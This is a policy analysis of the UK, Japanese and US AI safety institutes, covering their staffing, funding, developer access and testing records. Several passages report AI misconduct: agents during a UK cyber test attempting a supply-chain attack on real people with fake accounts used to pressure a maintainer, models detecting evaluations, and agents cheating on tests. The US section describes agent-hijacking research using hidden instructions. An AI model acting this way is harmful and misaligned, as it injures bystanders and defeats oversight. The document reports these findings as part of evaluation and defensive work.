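Many of the senior recruits came from the companies whose models the institute tests. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By October Irving had left and the institute had a new director, Henry de Zoete, but its staff kept publishing evaluations at much the same rate. That is a good sign, because an institute with fewer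 skilled staff might have stopped testing when its chief scientist left.

### Computing power and early access

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two national programs, the AI Research Resource and a project to build an exascale supercomputer. Other researchers also use these programs, so the institute's processor hours can't be worked out from their total value. One of the machines, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025.

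Two of the institute's 2026 projects suggest that its staff use a lot of computing and still have to ration it. In one, they found that letting an AI agent use more computing during a test changed its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, so an evaluator with a small computing budget could underestimate a model. In the other, they released a tool called optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

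Early access to models has always depended on the developers' consent. DSIT reports that the institute has access agreements with the major developers. The institute has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. It has used its access to models. In November 2025, for example, it published findings from testing an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would act against its users' intentions.

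### What the tests found

The institute's work on cyberattacks is good evidence that its evaluators can design tests as well as run them. They built two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step, and published results for seven models in early 2026. That spring they tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It did somewhat better than earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles where a model has to break into a system and find hidden text, and much better on multi-step attack simulations. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations.

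In July 2026 the institute compared open-weight models with the leading companies' closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The trends report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time in late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Both findings required testing many models consistently over a long period, which is more than one good test staged for a summit.

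The institute has also had an accident that could only happen to an organization running real tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved. The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they rely on. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The institute disclosed the incident within about a week, then tightened its security and monitoring.

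This reflects badly on how the institute contained the models it was testing. Its ability to run dangerous tests had outgrown its ability to run them safely, and headcount or budget figures would not have shown this. But the staff detected the problem themselves, published it, and turned it into a new evaluation within two months.

### Early investment, not recoupling

Under the rule for judging cases, an institute can recouple only if it started with little technical capacity. The British institute was already testing models in the month it was founded, so it doesn't qualify.

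Even counting from April 2023, when the taskforce was only an announcement, the seven months before Bletchley are better described as a hiring delay than as symbolic adoption. Every public body has a period like that, and this one already had its money. The institute later outgrew its early hiring target of 50 to 60 technical researchers, but that growth expanded work already under way rather than turning a symbolic body into a capable one.

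The government's motives may still have been partly symbolic, since Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at a summit he was hosting. A government can want prestige and also pay for evaluators, and here the wish for prestige may have helped secure the money.

Britain's timetable is a useful but demanding benchmark for other countries. Its institute first tested unreleased models about three months after it was founded and published its first results at about six months. An institute that has produced nothing after two years can't blame the time it takes to set up a test, but it could reasonably point to Britain's early advantages. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of the people the British institute wanted already lived there, and few other governments had £100 million ready before they had named their institute.

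### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

Developer access proved much less secure than staff or computing power. A warning came in June 2026, when the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. On 1 September Anthropic launched a successor for cybersecurity and the life sciences, Claude Mythos 5.1, and gave it only to a set of American organizations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British institute before releasing a model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that similar testing bodies in the United States did get access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and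 international partners.

At that point the problem seemed confined to one company. In the same week the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as having "critical" cybersecurity capability.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's summary of the Politico report, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that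 the White House had made the request "because they’re American companies". The affected models reportedly included Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The official said the policy had applied to every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless the Americans had already finished their own review. Most accounts say the White House asked the companies to stop sharing, but Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that it "ordered" them to, and that this was why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. If so, the policy was in force more than three weeks before anyone reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

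The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that Britain would keep its early access. He said the institute also had access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had held back from the public over safety concerns (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

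Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap from launch to the news of the reversal was about 40 days. Even a 17-day interruption is long for early testing. The main purpose of an early test is to find problems in time for the developer to fix them before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models between 1 and 22 September.

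During the interruption the institute kept its evaluators, budget and computers. On 28 September it published the evaluation that grew out of its July accident, finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Three days later it described the new security measures for its own tests. The staff could still work on released models, open-weight models and their own methods, but they could not see the newest American models before release, and hiring more people would not have changed that.

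### The case against voluntary access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and bringing scarce talent into government. But they criticize the way it works for depending on developers' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. After September, they argue, it can no longer take its access for granted. They want it to rely less on tests before release, support a British industry of independent AI auditors, and do more research on neglected problems, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. They also warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset.

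A British law requiring developers to submit their models before selling them in Britain might not have helped in September, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there and the obstacle was a foreign government. An American company facing both a British legal duty and a conflicting White House request might have launched later in Britain, or not at all. A statute would protect the institute if a developer lost interest in cooperating, but diplomacy was probably the better way to respond to a decision in Washington, and it worked within weeks. It may have worked partly because the institute's tests were worth having, an argument that an institute with less technical capacity could not have made.

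A broader objection is that an institute without powers cannot hold anyone to account, even with full access. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost compares six ways of governing AI, including the British institute. His standard of accountability requires that an overseer be able to observe what the other party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Voluntary access gives the institute much of the first ability, perhaps some of the second, and none of the third. Rost also points out that recent models can detect evaluations and change their behavior, so more access would not guarantee accurate results.

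The institute's defenders can reply that developers act on its findings. According to The Star, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The government's announcement of the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes safeguards as improving and the institute as working with companies to strengthen them. Both points are plausible, but neither shows how much would have improved without the institute, and the second comes from the government that pays for it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC in October 2026 that Britain is the best in the world at this kind of testing. Microsoft is one of the institute's partners, but it also has its own testers, which puts it in a good position to judge.

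Other critics object to the narrower remit that came with the 2025 change of name. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont, then the director, called it "a clearer, more focused remit". The institute's work since then has been broader than its new name implies. It has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, whether they flatter users, and how much they raise productivity at work. Its list of research areas includes human influence and the resilience of society. The critics are right about bias and freedom of speech, which the new remit dropped and which have no heading on that list. The narrower remit limits what the institute studies, but its technical staff has kept growing.

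## Has Japan's institute moved from writing guides to testing models?

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain's, and for two years the institute mostly wrote guides for companies. Its case is the closest test of the theory of recoupling, because the Japanese government itself described the gap between the institute's purpose and its work, and then tried to close it. By July 2026 the government had found far more money and drawn up a staffing plan, but the work the institute reported was still mainly guides.

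### The Cabinet Office's verdict

In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April for strengthening the institute, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted 31 staff, including people who also had jobs at RIKEN, a national research institute, or at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the public body that houses the institute. It put the budget at ¥380 million, from a mid-year supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). The director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo Holdings.

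The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the staff, money and other resources for technical research. It could neither build evaluation tools nor evaluate models itself, the office wrote, and had produced only AI safety guides for companies. The institute was not checking models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, or for attempts to steer users' opinions. Its counterparts abroad had their own test facilities and computing power and tested advanced models before release.

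The people in Japan who knew how to do this work were at its national research institutes, which the safety institute had no power to direct. It used their results instead. For example, the National Institute of Informatics created a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the safety institute gave it to other countries under its own name. The safety institute had also recently begun hiring companies. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information, which the safety institute also published under its own name.

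The Cabinet Office had an interest in describing the institute as weak, because it was arguing for a bigger institute and for a share of control over it. The economy ministry, which supervised the institute with the Digital Agency, had more reason to defend it but came to much the same view. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), the ministry's spending plan from January, described the institute's staff and budget as weak and its safety and security functions as inadequate. The ministry was also asking for money, so neither document is neutral. But the institute itself listed the ability to evaluate AI in-house as a future goal, which suggests it did not yet have that ability.

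Whether the institute was failing at its job depends on which description of the job one uses. Its formal duties were to study standards and methods for safety evaluation and to work with foreign institutes. Writing guides fits these duties well, and none of them requires testing a model. But the Cabinet Office also described a broader role, calling the institute a public third-party body that verifies the safety and reliability of AI from an expert and neutral position.

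### Two years of guides, and some technical work

Japan's institute, J-AISI, published its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) on 31 March, covering its work in the previous fiscal year. It published or revised guides to evaluation, red-teaming, data quality and responding to AI incidents, and a handbook for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. It also ran working groups with more than 30 organizations and held an international forum in Hiroshima with the Cabinet Office. Apart from joint exercises with other countries, it reported no findings about any particular model, which matches the focus on activity over results that Meyer and Rowan described.

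The guides may well be useful to companies, and some technical work went into them. When J-AISI revised its red-teaming guide in March 2025, it added detailed procedures and reports from a trial attack on a prototype AI system. It also published an academic paper on known attacks on AI systems in June 2025, but the paper drew on other people's publications rather than new tests.

The joint exercises are better evidence against the Cabinet Office's verdict. Members of the international network tested models together, and reports on the second and third exercises came out in mid-2025. The second exercise covered evaluating models in different languages. The Cabinet Office credited J-AISI with leading the network's work on joint testing, but J-AISI did not specify who did the Japanese share. Researchers at its partner institutes may have done much of it, as was usual for J-AISI. If J-AISI's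 own staff ran the tests, the Cabinet Office was too harsh, because Japan was already doing a little testing of its own in 2025.

The evaluation tool is weaker evidence. J-AISI said it had developed the tool, and released the code and data publicly in September 2025. But this is almost certainly the tool that the Cabinet Office attributed to NEC and other contractors. It is meant to help companies check their own AI systems against the institute's guides, and about ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements. Even if J-AISI's staff had written all the code, publishing a tool for others to use would not be the same as testing a model.

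J-AISI had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. It acknowledged that it found recruiting hard because AI specialists were scarce and civil service rules limited pay. It also called itself a "virtual organization", whose members work under different rules for handling information and answer to several layers of committees. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organizations take part. This arrangement suits writing guides, since each ministry can comment on them, but it would be awkward for testing unreleased models, because a developer would want to know exactly who could see its model and under what rules. The Cabinet Office's draft proposes using Japan's security clearance system to protect such information.

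### From a memorandum to an order for 200 staff

J-AISI took its first step toward developer access before the government promised it more staff. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the same day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. J-AISI and Anthropic agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring models' abilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology was going.

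None of those commitments gives the institute a model to test before release. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed testing new products from companies with such memoranda as a future task for the institute.

In December, a government draft of Japan's first AI Basic Plan called for the institute to double its staff "immediately" from roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

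Four days earlier, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自民党) had gone further in its emergency proposals, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. The subcommittee accepted that the institute would have to rely on other public bodies and companies at first, but wanted it to build its own technical capacity later and get better at evaluating cyberattacks and defenses.

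The subcommittee named Britain's institute as the benchmark and proposed 60 staff as a first step. It also proposed that every ministry lend the institute people, and that the institute be able to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. It wanted the Cabinet Office to share control of the institute, and both the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry to fund it steadily. These proposals are sensible because they address the reasons the institute was struggling to hire as well as the number of posts.

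On the same day, 19 December, Takaichi ordered two of her ministers to aim for 200 staff, the same number as Britain's institute, and to recruit them from every ministry, from industry and from universities. Only about half of the British institute's staff are technical, so Japan could match the total and still have far fewer people who can test a model.

The Cabinet Office's roadmap is also more modest than the prime minister's order, which asked for 200 staff. It sets a target of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, five years after the institute's founding. It gives no date for reaching 200. Officials may have judged that number unrealistic. The comments they collected in March included advice to set priorities that fit the institute's resources and timetable.

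### What the ¥8.8 billion buys

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, which had about 30 people. This was about 23 times the ¥380 million of a year earlier. It is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the British institute's annual budget, at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used in its comparison with Britain.

The Cabinet Office listed four uses for the money:

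- methods for evaluating AI, mainly the safety of its output in Japanese, which the institute would offer to companies;
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision;
- research, guidelines and work toward international standards on the safety of robots that work alongside people;
- a study on how to evaluate advanced models, agents and robots before release, as a step toward a dedicated test facility.

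Only the last of these is directly about testing advanced models before release, and it pays for a study of how to build a test facility, not for the facility itself. The Cabinet Office's heading for the whole package mentions test facilities and computing resources, so some of the money may go toward equipment.

Much of the rest will go to other organizations. Another public body, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, will do the robot research on commission. In an earlier Cabinet Office paper responding to the party's proposals, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, the safety institute was going to do this work jointly with that body, but by April the plan was to commission the work from it instead.

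The economy ministry's plan for the agent tools and evaluation benchmarks follows the same pattern. The Cabinet Office funds the institute through the ministry and IPA, and the institute contracts companies to do the surveys, build the tools and write the datasets. By March 2027, when the work ends, the ministry wants one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new AI systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The institute could deliver all of this on time without hiring an evaluator or testing an advanced model.

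There is a reasonable case for contracting, because the institute can hire a company faster than it can recruit a team, and Japanese researchers outside the institute already have the skills. The Cabinet Office presented the approach as a deliberate "Japanese model", in which government and industry develop benchmarks together and the government keeps the ability to evaluate AI for itself. Keeping that ability still requires evaluators inside the institute.

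The money is also temporary. In its request for the regular fiscal 2026 budget, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Cabinet Office apparently sought only about ¥680 million for AI-agent security work involving the institute and other bodies. Officials drew up that request before Takaichi's order, so it does not show what she was willing to spend. But the institute will need a larger regular budget to keep 60 or 100 people, and in April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still considering how to provide one.

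### Thirteen officials, few of them evaluators

In mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend the institute staff. It wanted 13 people, mostly middle-ranking officials, to start between April and July and stay for one or two years, though the number was still under discussion. The Cabinet Office divided the posts as follows.

| Main task | Posts |
|---|---|
| Running the institute: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel, rules, dealings with government and companies | 3 |
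| Working with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as health care and finance, data quality, certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Surveying how people use AI, including misuse | 1 |

The first two rows are administrative jobs. The five people in the third row would mainly produce more guidelines, work the institute already knew how to do. The three security officials might do some technical work, but their job descriptions do not mention testing models. If all 13 arrived and nobody left, the institute would grow from 31 to 44 people but might gain no evaluators.

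The institute does need some of these people. Somebody has to manage contracts worth billions of yen, and researchers who do it will have less time for research. Officials who know the health or finance ministry can also help get the institute's findings into those ministries' rules.

The Cabinet Office wrote that, besides taking secondees, the institute was hiring AI specialists, mainly researchers, to reach 60 staff. To grow from 31 to 60, it would need 16 more people even after adding all 13 secondees. If most of those 16 can design and run tests, they will matter much more than the secondees. But limits on civil servants' pay make such specialists the hardest to recruit.

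The short terms are another difficulty. An official who arrived in April 2026 for one year would leave in spring 2027, around the time the institute is due to finish its new tools. Such rotation is normal in the Japanese civil service, but it matters more for an evaluator than for a contracts manager because evaluators take longer to replace.

### What had changed by late 2026

The institute had reorganized by the summer. In March its secretariat had six teams, and the listed duty closest to testing was "technical verification", one of the technology team's several tasks. An overview dated 1 July (J-AISI, 2026) lists three teams, for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. New evaluators could reasonably join the evaluation and research team, but J-AISI did not give its size. The deliverables in the overview were still guides, along with a map of AI safety activities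 and an annual report.

The changes to pay and control were moving slowly. Early in 2026 the Cabinet Office expected the economy ministry and IPA to adjust their pay rules so that the institute could offer high and flexible salaries. At the end of March J-AISI still described pay as an obstacle. Parliament has to change the law before the Cabinet Office can share control of the institute, and the Cabinet Office planned to study this change during the spring. On 1 July the secretariat was still under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, so the Cabinet Office did not yet share control.

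In July the government revised its AI Basic Plan, about six months after adopting the first one. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, citing the news agency Jiji Press, reports that the government drafted the revision with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government promised to recruit more people with technical expertise for the institute and to prepare environments for evaluating AI. It also wanted ministries to use evaluation results when they revise their rules.

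The second plan gives the institute a clearer duty to test models. The institute is to evaluate the cybersecurity abilities of AI models and assess highly capable models for national security threats before those threats materialize. This is a real change from the original instruction to study evaluation methods, and critics can check whether the institute does the testing. However, the passages on strengthening the institute set no staff target or deadline, while the first plan at least called for staff to double immediately.

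The plan also describes the institute as already "responsible for the technical evaluation of AI models" and says the government has strengthened its functions. Three months earlier, the Cabinet Office had written that the institute could not evaluate models at all. The reorganization and new money may justify some of the change in tone, but neither had yet led to a published evaluation of an advanced model.

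The most concrete news about testing that autumn came from one of the institute's partners, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). On 14 October it announced a project with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet. They aim to launch a platform that automatically and repeatedly tests generative AI with tricky questions in the fiscal year starting in April 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). The government had set aside money for this kind of platform in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office's budget table lists that money under the internal affairs ministry, separately from the safety institute's funding.

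The Cabinet Office wants the institute to try out new evaluation technology from NICT and other partners. Tests that the institute's staff ran on NICT's platform would count as the institute's own testing. But if NICT's researchers ran the tests and the institute only published the results, Japan would have more technical capacity while the institute kept working as it had with NEC's tool.

A week before that announcement, the institute held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. About 30 people took part over two days, and the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on red-teaming systems that handle more than one kind of data, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The Japanese staff may have learned something useful, but holding a workshop doesn't show that the institute is testing models itself.

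### Recoupling under way

Japan's institute meets the first condition for recoupling because it started with little technical capacity, as its own government said. It has not clearly met the second, which is to do its own testing. The joint exercises of 2025 might count if its staff ran them, but they would be weak evidence that the institute now works as a testing body.

Still, the change has gone beyond an announcement. The government has provided money, the institute has been recruiting researchers and has set up an evaluation team, and the second Basic Plan gives it models to evaluate. Recoupling is therefore under way but not achieved. Japan has made the most progress on evaluators, since it has funded some of the hiring. A dedicated test facility was still being studied in April, and the Anthropic memorandum provides for cooperation on methods but does not guarantee early access.

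The slow pace partly follows the Cabinet Office's plan. Its roadmap has the institute build an evaluation environment before carrying out evaluations on subjects that include chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute has until March 2027 to reach its target of 60 staff, so calling the plan a failure in late 2026 would be premature. If it reaches 60 and still mainly produces guides and contractors' tools, lack of money will no longer be a good explanation for the slow pace.

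## Has the American institute gained capacity or lost it?

The US center gained access to more developers' models up to May 2026, while its regular budget stayed at its 2024 level. It published test results until that spring, so it can certainly test models. In June the White House stopped the center's public reports, and outsiders have since had little evidence of whether the center's technical capacity is growing or shrinking. The government as a whole gained much more power over AI developers, but other agencies made decisions that the center might have expected to shape.

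### A start on $10 million

The Commerce Department founded the institute in November 2023 inside NIST, its standards agency. Congress gave NIST up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 to set up the institute, while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte asked for another $10 million but didn't get it.

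In July 2024 the institute received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists evaluation tools and tests of models and their safeguards among the uses of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to let the institute test their models. NIST lists two joint tests with the British institute from around the time of the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, both on models that had not yet been released.

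The American institute was therefore testing unreleased models about a year after its founding, while Britain's took three months. It comes closer than Britain's to having had a symbolic phase, because in October 2024 Araujo and colleagues could find no account from it of any evaluation work. But Congress funded it in its first year, and it was testing models soon after the second sum of money arrived. A slow start on a small budget explains this record better than symbolic adoption does.

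### What its evaluators built

In 2025 and early 2026 the center designed new tests, which takes more skill than running existing ones. In January 2025 its staff published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of the user. According to a briefing for NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026), the staff built a replica of Google's office software from scratch, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and released their improved evaluation code.

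The staff also built an automated attacker to measure how much effort it takes to break a given model, because ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. The system uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most successful attempts. It produced strong attacks against leading models, and in its tests Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones. In other research, the staff documented how AI agents cheat on standardized tests.

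The first renaming, in June 2025, changed the center's priorities more than its methods. NIST announced that the center would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. By March 2026 the center listed five focus areas, including spreading American AI and tracking competition with China, and did not name safety in any of them. But its staff kept testing what models could contribute to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons.

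President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for published evaluations of Chinese models, including of how closely they follow the Communist Party's line. The center published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Like the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, these evaluations show that it had evaluators and compute. They are not evidence that the center was independent, because the subject suited the administration.

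### Agreements with five developers

The center's memoranda with developers are unusually useful for testing. According to NIST's briefing, the memoranda give staff privileged access to models before and after release. They also waive the companies' terms of service, so staff can try to break a model's safeguards without violating its license. The center shares its results with the developer in confidence.

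In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It then had agreements with at least five developers, up from two. Later that month the department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer. The removal does not in itself cancel the agreements, but it makes them harder for outsiders to check.

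The center has used at least some of this access. Transformer reports that its staff seem to have tested an advanced Anthropic model in June, days before the government restricted it. For the three newer partners, the only public evidence is an announcement.

### Staff, money and compute

Between 2024 and 2026 the number of agreements grew much faster than the money.

| | End of 2024 | Spring and summer 2026 | November 2026 |
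|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No public figure | Less than a third of Britain's | No public figure; some departures |
| Money | $10 million for the year, plus a one-time $10 million | About $15 million for the year | $10 million a year |
| Compute | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
| Developers with agreements | 2 | At least 5 | No announced change |

Transformer reported in July 2026 that the American center had less than a third as many staff as the British institute. That means fewer than about 67 people if the comparison is with the British institute's whole workforce of about 200, or fewer than about 35 if it is only with the technical staff of just over 100. Either way, the American center was much smaller, even though the United States has far more leading developers than Britain.

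CAISI was still trying to grow in March 2026, when it was advertising for AI experts (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). But NIST, its parent agency, had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, including about 89 in its Information Technology Laboratory (CyberScoop, 2026). Nobody has said publicly how many of the 700 were at CAISI.

Congress provided $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. Transformer's estimate of $15 million for 2026 includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. This is apparently the same $10 million that the fund announced in 2024, which Stevens called a one-time grant. Whether it was a loan or a grant, the center cannot count on it every year.

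In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer had put British funding at almost six times the American figure. The two comparisons roughly agree once the loan is taken into account, because eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million.

Compute is the least documented part of the center's capacity. Its staff clearly have enough to run large open-weight models, but without a figure for processor hours, we cannot tell whether they have enough for the long, repeated tests that Britain's institute runs.

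### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. He was out after four days. The department says it picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, and the Associated Press says simply that he was hired and fired. Whichever account is right, the center lost a director with inside knowledge of two of the companies it tests.

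His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department gave no reason and promised a new director within weeks, according to Quartz (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only on 3 June, became acting head of the center and still held both jobs in November. The Associated Press also mentions that staff have left but gives no numbers.

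The center has lost directors, but Transformer's sources said in July that its testing and research were continuing much as before. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, and it had a reputation for some of the best technical staff in Washington. But without a permanent director, the center has nobody with a settled mandate to argue for its budget or defend its right to publish.

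### The government's growing leverage

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the government asks developers for voluntary access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they release the models to selected "trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The government had compulsory tools too. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led Anthropic to take them offline for a time. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. After that, a developer asked to volunteer a model would know that the government might use compulsory measures if it refused.

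According to Transformer, the center played only a marginal part in these decisions. Fall was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model's capabilities and later held technical meetings with the company. But the outcome depended on a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The center had tested the model, but its results seem to have had little effect on what the government did, a pattern that resembles Bromley and Powell's means-ends gap.

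### Who does the testing now

Before the order, the center coordinated the government's testing. It had founded and still chaired a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, whose members supplied specialist knowledge. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy, the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, along with its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

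The order gave the main task in cybersecurity to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA rather than the center. They are to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers are then asked to submit. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing.

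The center is still involved in testing. The Journal expected it to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, and in October Reuters still described it as having a role in the framework for testing models before release. How the work is divided is unclear because the rules are secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finalized the framework on 3 August without disclosing its text, the measures it uses or its starting date. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that it was still not public.

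The NSA probably now has the final say on cyberattacks, while the center probably does much of the general testing and some of the work on chemistry and biology. NIST has also opened a separate evaluation platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

The government's access to unreleased models and the center's agreements both grew in 2026, but the center's regular funding did not. The NSA has far more money and experience with secret work than the center, and the United States may well have become better at testing models for cyberattacks. That would increase national capacity, but it would not show that the center itself had become stronger.

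### Closer to the White House

The center was renamed a second time because official vocabulary changed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". His preferred term is "super intelligence". The center became CAISSI, but the new name does not imply a change in its staff or duties.

A change in who controls the center was more substantive. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarized. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about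 AI. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, wrote that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

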